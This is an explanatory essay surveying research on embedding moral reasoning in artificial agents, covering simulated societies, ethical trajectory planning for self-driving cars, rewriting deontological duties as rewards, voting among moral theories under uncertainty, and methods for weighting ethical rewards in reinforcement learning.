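*A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict* (Kremer-Herman and Milkowski, 2025) compares greedy agents with utilitarian ones in Sugarscape, a simulated society on a grid. Agents gather two resources, sugar and spice, and die if they run out. They can also trade, lend, reproduce, catch diseases and kill poorer members of other tribes for loot.

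A greedy agent makes whichever move brings it the most resources. A utilitarian agent follows a procedure based on the work of Jeremy Bentham. For each possible move, it estimates how happy or unhappy the move would make those most affected, adds up the estimates and picks the move with the highest total. Some societies of greedy agents also received a basic income of one sugar and one spice per agent per step.

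Each society started with 250 agents and ran for 5,000 steps, or until all of them died. The researchers ran every setting from the same 200 random starting positions. More tribes meant more potential victims, and a higher limit on loot made killing more profitable.

| Tribes | Loot limit | Greedy: died out | Greedy with basic income: died out | Utilitarian: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
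| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

Without a basic income, the utilitarian societies survived all 200 runs in every setting. With four tribes and a loot limit of 2, they had about half as much killing as the greedy societies in the violent early steps, but greedy societies with a basic income had larger populations on average.

This is good evidence that a society of these agents does better when they all count everyone's interests than when they are all greedy. It is much weaker evidence for utilitarianism as a moral theory, which Kremer-Herman and Milkowski don't claim is best. They compared it with greed, not with another ethical theory, and a society whose agents simply refused to kill might have survived just as often. Vishwanath and colleagues found the same gap across the field, where researchers usually test an ethical agent against one with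 no ethics.

The measures of success, such as survival, lifespan and happiness, are also outcomes that a utilitarian would choose. A Kantian would want to know whether agents killed innocent neighbours, and some of the utilitarian agents did. The utilitarian societies also contained no greedy agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player exploited the utilitarian one every time. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski leave how many greedy agents a cooperative society can withstand to later work. Finally, Sugarscape's agents follow a hand-written decision procedure rather than learning from a reward, so the study avoids most of the ways training can go wrong.

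In *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents*, Kremer-Herman and Jiang gave an agent's own happiness a weight of s and every other person's happiness a weight of 1 − s. An egoist has s = 1, a utilitarian 0.5 and an altruist 0. Suppose a move lowers the agent's happiness by 3 points and raises that of four neighbours by 1 point each. The altruist and the utilitarian make the move, but the egoist doesn't. If the agent would lose 10 points instead, only the altruist makes it.

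Of 200 societies of each kind, 89 egoist and 83 altruist societies died out, but no utilitarian ones did. The altruists often gave up what they needed to survive for a small benefit to someone else. Kremer-Herman and Jiang then let the weight each agent placed on itself change, so that it rose by 0.01 when the agent's reserves shrank and fell by 0.01 otherwise. With this change, only 26 of the societies that began as egoist died out, and their average weight on themselves settled at about 0.52. But 13 of the societies that began as utilitarian died out, because agents became too unselfish in the dangerous early steps.

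Equal weights worked best in this world because they made societies collapse less often. A utilitarian would use equal weights even if they made collapse more frequent, because utilitarians believe everyone's welfare matters equally.

### Dividing risk among road users

A self-driving car affects people who did not agree to its use. If it keeps further from a lorry, for example, it may protect its passenger but endanger a cyclist. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that distributes these risks by weighting ethical principles.

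The planner generates many possible paths for the next few moments. For each path and each road user, it calculates a risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends on things like speed, mass and angle of impact, and never on a person's age or gender. If any path keeps risk below a set maximum, the planner ignores those that don't. It then picks the path with the lowest cost, counting risk, comfort and progress. The risk part of the cost has four terms:

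- the average risk to all road users, which is the utilitarian term;
- the average gap in risk between pairs of road users, for equality;
- the greatest harm anyone could suffer, raised to a chosen power, for maximin;
- a deduction for risk to people who are responsible for creating it, such as someone who breaks traffic rules.

Suppose the car has a passenger and is about to overtake a cyclist.

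| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 0 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Wide, near oncoming traffic | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.004 |

If the car minimizes only the average, it takes the close path. If the gap gets the same weight as the average, the close path scores 0.024 and the wide path 0.014, where lower is better, so the car takes the wide path and its passenger bears more of the risk.

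The maximin term ignores probability. If the worst possible crash has a harm of 0.8 on the close path and 0.9 on the wide one, the difference of 0.1 outweighs everything else in the example, however unlikely the crash is. Raising harm to a high power shrinks the term, so the choice of power acts as another weight. The term also differs from Rawls's principle, because making the worst possible accident less severe isn't the same as improving the prospects of the person who faces the most risk.

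The responsibility term is the most contentious. It makes the car give less weight to the risk to a pedestrian who runs into the road illegally, and Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the pedestrian may be fleeing for their life. Their preprint also divides the total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the deduction for responsibility. With two people on the road, a literal reading of the formula would reward the car for endangering anyone whose responsibility score was above 0.5. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the design should never raise a responsible person's risk without some benefit, so they presumably intended to divide both.

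Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes and compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the equal-weight planner produced much lower risks for other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, and similar risks for the car. In the simulated accidents, however, harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under both planners. They attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They didn't test the responsibility term, because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car.

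Equal weights were only an example. The researchers want society to choose the weights and the maximum risk, and they suggest that the right values may differ between countries. Any choice of weights also depends on the car's risk estimates being right for everybody. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports that the risk from another road user's perspective generally differs from the risk the car calculates, and that reducing one may increase the other.

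### Duties that depend on who acts

The main objection to all these translations is that duties and rights concern what people do to each other, not how much good or bad results. Suppose a security robot can prevent two murders only by killing an innocent bystander. If the reward is −1 for every killing, whoever commits it, the robot gets −1 for killing the bystander and −2 for doing nothing, so it maximizes its reward by killing the bystander. Many people think this would violate the bystander's rights, even though it leads to fewer killings.

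Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, explains why no ranking of outcomes that is the same for everyone can capture such a restriction. Suppose two robots, A and B, must both obey it. Since A must not kill one person to stop B killing two, "B kills two" has to rank above "A kills one". By the same reasoning, "A kills two" has to rank above "B kills one". Surely it is also worse for either robot to kill two people than one, so "A kills one" ranks above "A kills two", and "B kills one" above "B kills two". Together, these judgements put "A kills one" above "A kills two", "A kills two" above "B kills one", "B kills one" above "B kills two", and "B kills two" above "A kills one", which is a circle, so no ranking can satisfy them all.

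The usual reply is to give each agent its own ranking. If the robot loses a point only for killings it commits itself, standing by scores 0 and killing scores −1, so it refuses to kill. This is easy to express as a reward because each agent already has its own reward function. The deontological reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, penalises the agent's own defections and not the other player's.

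Philosophers call rewriting a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes "consequentialising". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, act-consequentialism holds that an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome, and different ways of ranking outcomes produce different versions of the theory. In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Douglas Portmore argues that any plausible moral theory can be rewritten this way, by treating whatever the theory counts as relevant to whether an act is right as relevant to how good the outcome is. For example, if lying is wrong, an outcome in which you have lied ranks lower for you.

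The recipe also works for restrictions that aren't absolute. Emet notes that an absolute ban on killing would apply even if one killing were the only way to prevent the end of all sentient life, which seems implausible. If the robot loses 1 point for every death and another 1,000 for killing someone itself, it will kill only to save more than 1,001 people. But because the penalty is finite, the robot will also accept a small risk of killing someone for a moderate gain.

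Personal rankings have to be adjusted further when an agent's own acts conflict. Suppose the robot has a fault that will make it kill two people tomorrow unless it kills one today. If its ranking counts only its own killings, at −1 each, it should kill today, because −1 is better than −2. Someone who thinks this killing is also forbidden has to make the ranking depend on when the act happens as well as who commits it. A discount factor below 0.5 per day would do that, but it would also make the robot neglect almost everything beyond the next day.

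*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends a different reply, that one shared ranking can include restrictions if it assesses outcomes in the first person, as in "I kill someone". Similarly, every robot's reward function can contain the same line of code, "subtract a point if this agent kills", where "this agent" refers to the robot running it.

### What the recipe leaves out

Even if the recipe works, it produces a ranking of outcomes, and a reward function can't reproduce every ranking. For instance, an absolute ban on lying gives avoiding lies strict priority over every other value, and no finite penalty can match that when the benefits of lying have no upper limit.

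Permissions are also difficult to express in a reward function. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) describes common-sense morality as a combination of constraints, special obligations and permissions. Constraints can become penalties for the agent's own acts, and special obligations, such as a parent's to a child, can become extra weight on particular people. A permission lets you put your own interests first without requiring it. Setting an agent's weight on itself to 0.7 instead of 0.5 makes some selfish acts compulsory, because the agent must choose whatever scores highest. The designer can make two acts tie, but the smallest extra benefit on either side breaks the tie.

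Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that if every theory could be recast as consequentialist, consequentialism would have no content, since it would rule nothing out. Brown defines consequentialism precisely, starting from the idea of maximising the good, and shows that several kinds of theory don't fit the definition. These include theories that need a separate ranking for each agent and theories that allow moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. When an agent has a finite number of options, at least one must rank highest, so a maximiser always has something it may do. Even if a reward function gave every option a very low score, the agent would still treat the highest-scoring one as its best action.

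Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, considers it more important to ask whether recasting a theory is worthwhile than whether it can be done. *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, a forum post about a result by the philosopher Martin Peterson, argues that the result favours consequentialism. On this argument, consequentialists can account for rights, duties and virtues, while theories based on those can't account for why consequences matter. But reproducing a theory's verdicts doesn't reproduce its reasons. A Kantian thinks you shouldn't lie to Ana because you owe her the truth, not because a world containing your lie ranks lower. Deontologists can also care about consequences, as long as they don't think only consequences matter.

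The recipe is of limited use to a designer, even one who only needs the agent to act correctly, because someone must already know which acts the theory forbids before ranking their outcomes lower. A reward written to make one chosen policy optimal has the same drawback. The utilitarian sum is more useful in this respect. Given a measure of welfare, an agent can apply it to situations that its designer never considered, although the agent may then reach verdicts that the designer finds appalling.

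## Combining several moral theories in one agent

A designer who finds some utilitarian verdicts appalling may still think the theory is partly right, or may work for settlers who disagree about it. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty describe this doubt with credences, the probabilities a person assigns to competing theories. The obvious rule for an agent is to multiply each theory's reward by its credence and maximise the sum, which philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness.

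### Why the obvious rule depends on scale

Suppose the settlement's agent has promised the last dose of medicine to Ana, but splitting it between two other settlers would do more good. The designer has 70% credence in utilitarianism and 30% in a theory that requires keeping promises.

| Choice | Utilitarian score | Promise score | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with promise scores × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
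| Keep the promise | 4 | 1 | 3.1 | 32.8 |
| Break it | 6 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Multiplying the promise theory's scores by 100 changes neither its rankings nor the credences, but the agent now keeps its promise. If two options never differ by more than 10 points on the utilitarian scale, the promise theory will determine the agent's choice in every case that involves a promise, even if the agent's credence in that theory falls to 10%.

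This is like the problem of units for ordinary attributes, but harder to fix. Settlers care about both wealth and survival, so they can say how much of one would make up for losing some of the other. But a utilitarian sees no value in a promise apart from its effects, and a strict Kantian thinks no gain in welfare justifies breaking a promise. Neither theory provides a way to weigh its values against the other's.

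Even when theories share a common scale, one with very little credence can dominate the sum. Szabo, Criado and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. Suppose two theories with 45% credence each score an option, one at 5 points and the other at 6, and a third with 10% credence scores it at minus a million. Weighted by credence, the average is about −100,000 and the median is 5. Szabo and colleagues propose choosing the option with the highest median, or the highest average after trimming the extremes. With either method, though, a 10% chance of doing something monstrous may count for almost nothing.

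### Two ways for theories to vote

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, start from the principle that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of the scores it assigns, which they call proportional say. They draw on work by the philosophers Ted Lockhart, Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill. Following MacAskill, they would first add up the scores of any theories that share a scale, then hold a vote among the rest.

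In their first method, Nash voting, a separate program votes on behalf of each theory. Every program gets the same budget for a run. At each step it casts votes of any size for or against each action, and these votes use up part of its budget. The agent multiplies each program's votes by its credence in that program's theory and takes the action with the highest total. The programs are trained against one another, each to get the best result according to its own theory. Multiplying a theory's scores by 100 has no effect, because the best way to use the budget stays the same.

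Giving each program a budget in proportion to its theory's credence can reward splitting a theory in two. Suppose casting a vote of size v uses v² of the budget, and utilitarianism has 60% credence and deontology 40%. If both use their whole budgets, utilitarianism wins by √0.6 = 0.77 to √0.4 = 0.63. If somebody then divides deontology into two versions with 20% credence each, their votes total 2 × √0.2 = 0.89 and they win, even though both recommend what deontology recommended before. Giving every program the same budget and applying the credences afterwards avoids this.

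The second method, variance voting, leaves no room for tactics because the votes have to reflect each theory's actual scores:

vote for an action = credence × (action's expected score − average over all actions) / σ

Here σ measures how much the theory's scores typically vary between actions. It is the square root of the variance, averaged over the situations the agent meets. MacAskill and others had already argued for equalising variance, but for single choices between whole possible worlds. An agent takes many small steps, and the value of each depends on what it does next. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore calculate each theory's expected scores assuming that the compromise policy will choose the later actions, rather than the policy that is best under that theory alone.

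### What the agents did in trolley problems

The tests use small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit between 1 and 10 people, and the agent can divert it onto a track where it will hit one person. The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed. The deontological score counts only harm that the agent causes, so it is −1 for diverting the trolley and 0 for doing nothing.

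With Nash voting, the theory with more credence determined the action whether there were 2 or 10 people to save, because each program used all its votes on its preferred action. When a run contained two trolley problems, the programs learned to keep some votes for the second if the first had low stakes. Variance voting took the stakes into account even in a single problem. In a simplified task with one choice between two actions, variance voting diverts the trolley to save two people only if utilitarianism has at least 84% credence, but 37% is enough to save ten.

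In another version, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, do nothing, or compromise by diverting the trolley towards two people.

| Choice | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is neither theory's first choice but is tolerable under both. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never selected it, although it sometimes did when the programs were trained without information about which theory they would face. Variance voting selected it readily. When X is 6, diverting wins in the same simplified calculation for any credence in utilitarianism between about 25% and 80%.

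Variance voting did badly when the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" that scores −300 on the utilitarian scale and −10 on the deontological one. Neither theory would recommend this option, but including it increases the variance of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the deontological ones, which shrinks the utilitarian votes on everything else. In the simplified calculation, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley from ten people rises from 37% to 78%. Adding the option did not affect Nash voting.

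### What each method gives up

These failures are partly unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no deterministic voting rule can meet three conditions at once when there are at least three options: no single voter always decides, an option that everyone ranks below another never wins, and adding an option never changes the choice between the others. Variance voting violates the last condition. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting meets it but can select an option that every theory ranks below another, though they don't prove this. A credence-weighted sum meets all three conditions if the theories share a scale, because it uses comparisons of strength that a ranking doesn't contain, but those comparisons are disputed.

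Picking a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, doesn't solve the problem either. It never selects a compromise. And if a theory with 0.1% credence recommends shutting down the internet forever, an agent that picks afresh for each decision has a 63% chance of shutting it down within 1,000 decisions.

Variance voting has a milder form of this weakness. Suppose a theory with 1% credence is indifferent in all but one in 10,000 decisions. Its average variance is then tiny, so dividing by σ makes its vote in that one decision about 100 times as strong as that of a theory with an equally strong preference in every decision. That is enough to narrowly outweigh the other 99% of credence. This may be fair, since the theory has no influence on the other decisions, but a designer should know about it before adding an eccentric theory just in case.

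The experiments are illustrations more than tests. They use two theories in tiny worlds, with one training run per variant. Nash voting was often unstable.

### Averaging the verdicts of several principles

A cruder way to avoid the scale problem is to record only whether things got better or worse by each theory's standard. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) does this with a method called PriENE. After each action, the agent checks whether the society's total wellbeing rose (utilitarianism), whether its worst-off member gained (maximin), and whether wellbeing became more equal (egalitarianism). It averages the three results and adds the average to its ordinary, self-interested reward. This makes each principle's units irrelevant, but it also means a tiny improvement counts as much as a huge one.

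In the test, agents gather berries of different colours, some much more plentiful than others, and can throw berries to one another. A run ends after 200 steps or when every agent has died.

| Agents' principle | Inequality (Gini index) | Berries of the poorest agent | Total berries | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.1 | 95 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.1 | 101 |
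| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.5 | 106 |
| Egalitarianism | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.8 | 95 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.6 | 107 |

The combined agents came first or second on every measure in the table. Woodgate and Ajmeri call these results preliminary and don't report how much they vary, so a difference as small as 0.37 versus 0.38 may be due to chance. Oddly, the maximin agents had the highest total and the egalitarian agents did most for the poorest. Evidently the agents weren't maximising the principles they were named after. The table is therefore better evidence about which training signals work well in this game than about which moral theories do.

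### A weight that guarantees ethical behaviour

Vishwanath and colleagues found that many researchers add a reward for ethics to rewards for things like profit or efficiency. The designer then has to set the ethical reward's weight. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called ethical embedding, which calculates this weight so that the designer doesn't have to choose it.

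One design uses an ethical reward that subtracts a point each time the agent breaks a norm and adds up to a point for a praiseworthy act. An ethical policy never breaks a norm and earns as much praise as possible. The goal is to find the ethical policy that does the agent's ordinary task best. For example, suppose garbage blocks an agent's way to work. The agent can throw it aside, perhaps hitting somebody, or lose time by carrying it to a bin.

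The calculation first finds every policy that is best for some positive weight on the ethical reward. It then takes the two with the highest ethical returns and solves for the weight at which they tie.

| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
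| Carry it to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last two policies tie when 0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w, which gives w = 7. With a weight of 7.1, an agent using a simple learning algorithm settled within 1,500 runs on carrying the garbage to the bin.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight exists whenever the environment is finite and allows at least one ethical policy. If every available route involved hitting somebody, no weight would help. The proof is consistent with the earlier result that no finite penalty can enforce an absolute ban when the temptation has no upper limit, because the temptation is limited in a finite environment with discounting. The method assumes that the norms never contradict each other, so it leaves out genuine moral dilemmas, which most of the voting methods were designed to handle.

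The weight of 7.1 depends on the units of both rewards, so it doesn't mean that civility matters about seven times as much as getting to work. If someone moved the bin further away, the calculated weight would rise and the agent would accept the longer detour. A designer who chooses a trade-off decides how much delay is too much, whereas ethical embedding accepts whatever delay the ethical policy requires. Accepting any delay is reasonable for a norm against hurting people but less reasonable for praiseworthy acts. This is because some good acts go beyond duty, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues point out, and their definition of an ethical policy makes the agent perform as many of these as it can.

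The guarantee also covers only optimal policies. At a weight of 7.1, carrying the garbage to the bin scores 2.294 and merely avoiding people scores 2.282. An agent that learned slightly imperfectly could easily end up merely avoiding people, so a designer should leave a wider margin.

### Rare violations in larger worlds

In most realistic environments, designers cannot list all the best policies, so they try several weights and observe the results. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) compares this with other methods in Craftax, a survival game where killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. One alternative adjusts the penalty during training to keep the average number of kills within a budget. Another applies a budget to each run, so that the game score stops counting once the agent has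 killed more than one animal.

| Method | Average game score | Runs with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Budget for the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Budget for each run | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The fixed-weight agent also killed almost twice as often on average, so its bad runs don't show much about fixed weights in general. The two budgets make a fairer comparison, and there the gap is small. It was much larger for a second rule, which limited how much wood the agent could cut: 55% of runs went more than one unit over the limit with a budget for the average, and 10% with a budget for each run. (One of the training runs for that rule collapsed, and there were only three per setting.)

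Large fixed weights reduced violations to almost none, as expected from ethical embedding, and the agents kept about 84% of the score they earned without any rule. However, a fixed weight cannot express the view that one violation in a run is tolerable and two are not.

### Conflicts between values

An agent with several moral values needs a way to settle conflicts between them. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) reviews the options. An extension of ethical embedding calculates weights for several values at once from a value system that someone has specified. Another method, QSOM-MORL, learns to recognise dilemmas and settles them using the preferences people have expressed for that kind of situation. This seems a better fit for real disagreements, because a person who puts privacy before safety at home may reverse the order in a hospital.

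Deschamps and colleagues list four things an ethical agent should do: serve its user's preferences, adapt when values change, obey norms, and consider other agents. None of the methods they classify does more than two. They also note that these aims can conflict, for example when a user wants something the norms forbid.

Ghasemi and Crowley suggest giving each virtue its own reward and selecting only policies that reach a minimum on every reward, but someone still has to set the minimums.

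### Whose credences count

Ecoffet and Lehman say that credences could come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. A designer's credence is a judgement about which theory is true, while a survey measures how many people hold each theory. If 60% of settlers are utilitarians, that is weak evidence that utilitarianism is true, but it is a good reason to give utilitarianism a lot of weight in decisions about how the settlement is run.

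In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) treat credences as shares of a population and argue that they should change with the situation. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many others may need. The robot has little time to predict how long the insulin shortage will last, so the utilitarian case for saving the insulin is unreliable. Initial credences of 60% for utilitarianism and 40% for deontology become 13% and 87% when the robot scores the insulin, but don't change from the initial values when it scores the patient.

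If an agent's credence in each theory varies by option, it can choose an option that every theory ranks lower. In another version of the example, one theory gives the insulin 1 point and the patient 0, and the other gives them 4 and 3, so both favour the insulin. With credences in the two theories of 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient, the weighted totals are 2.2 and 2.61, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it isn't necessarily a fault.

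It looks more like a fault of scale. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores changes none of its preferences, but the totals become 1 and 0, so the robot saves the insulin. A utilitarian can also account for an unreliable prediction without changing the population's credences, by multiplying the lives the insulin might save by the probability that it will be needed.

If the agent's credences come from a survey, respondents can gain by exaggerating. Suppose five settlers report credences in utilitarianism of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the agent uses the average, 0.5. The settler at 0.6 can claim to be certain and raise the average to 0.58, which is closer to their own view. The median would stay at 0.5, so it is the safer choice when there are only two theories. The voting method also matters, because a Nash vote on a single decision gives a 40% minority nothing, while variance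 voting might find a compromise.

Letting each user set the weights is fine when the results affect only that user. Deschamps and colleagues describe a car passenger with back pain who puts comfort and low cost well ahead of speed, and there is no reason to overrule that preference. But the passenger shouldn't decide how much risk a pedestrian bears. MORAL, a method in their review, limits users' influence by learning several reward functions from experts' demonstrations and letting the user choose only the weights between them. In experiments, a hostile user could not teach the agent to do things the experts had actively avoided, though nobody has proved that this always holds.

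The settlers should decide together on the weights that affect everyone, but they don't have to name credences to do it. Ecoffet and Lehman train their agents across a wide range of credences, so a designer can change the credences later without retraining. The designer could use such an agent to show the settlers what it would do about Ana's medicine, and in a few dozen other hard cases, at credences of 30%, 50% and 70%. The settlers could then choose between the resulting sets of decisions.
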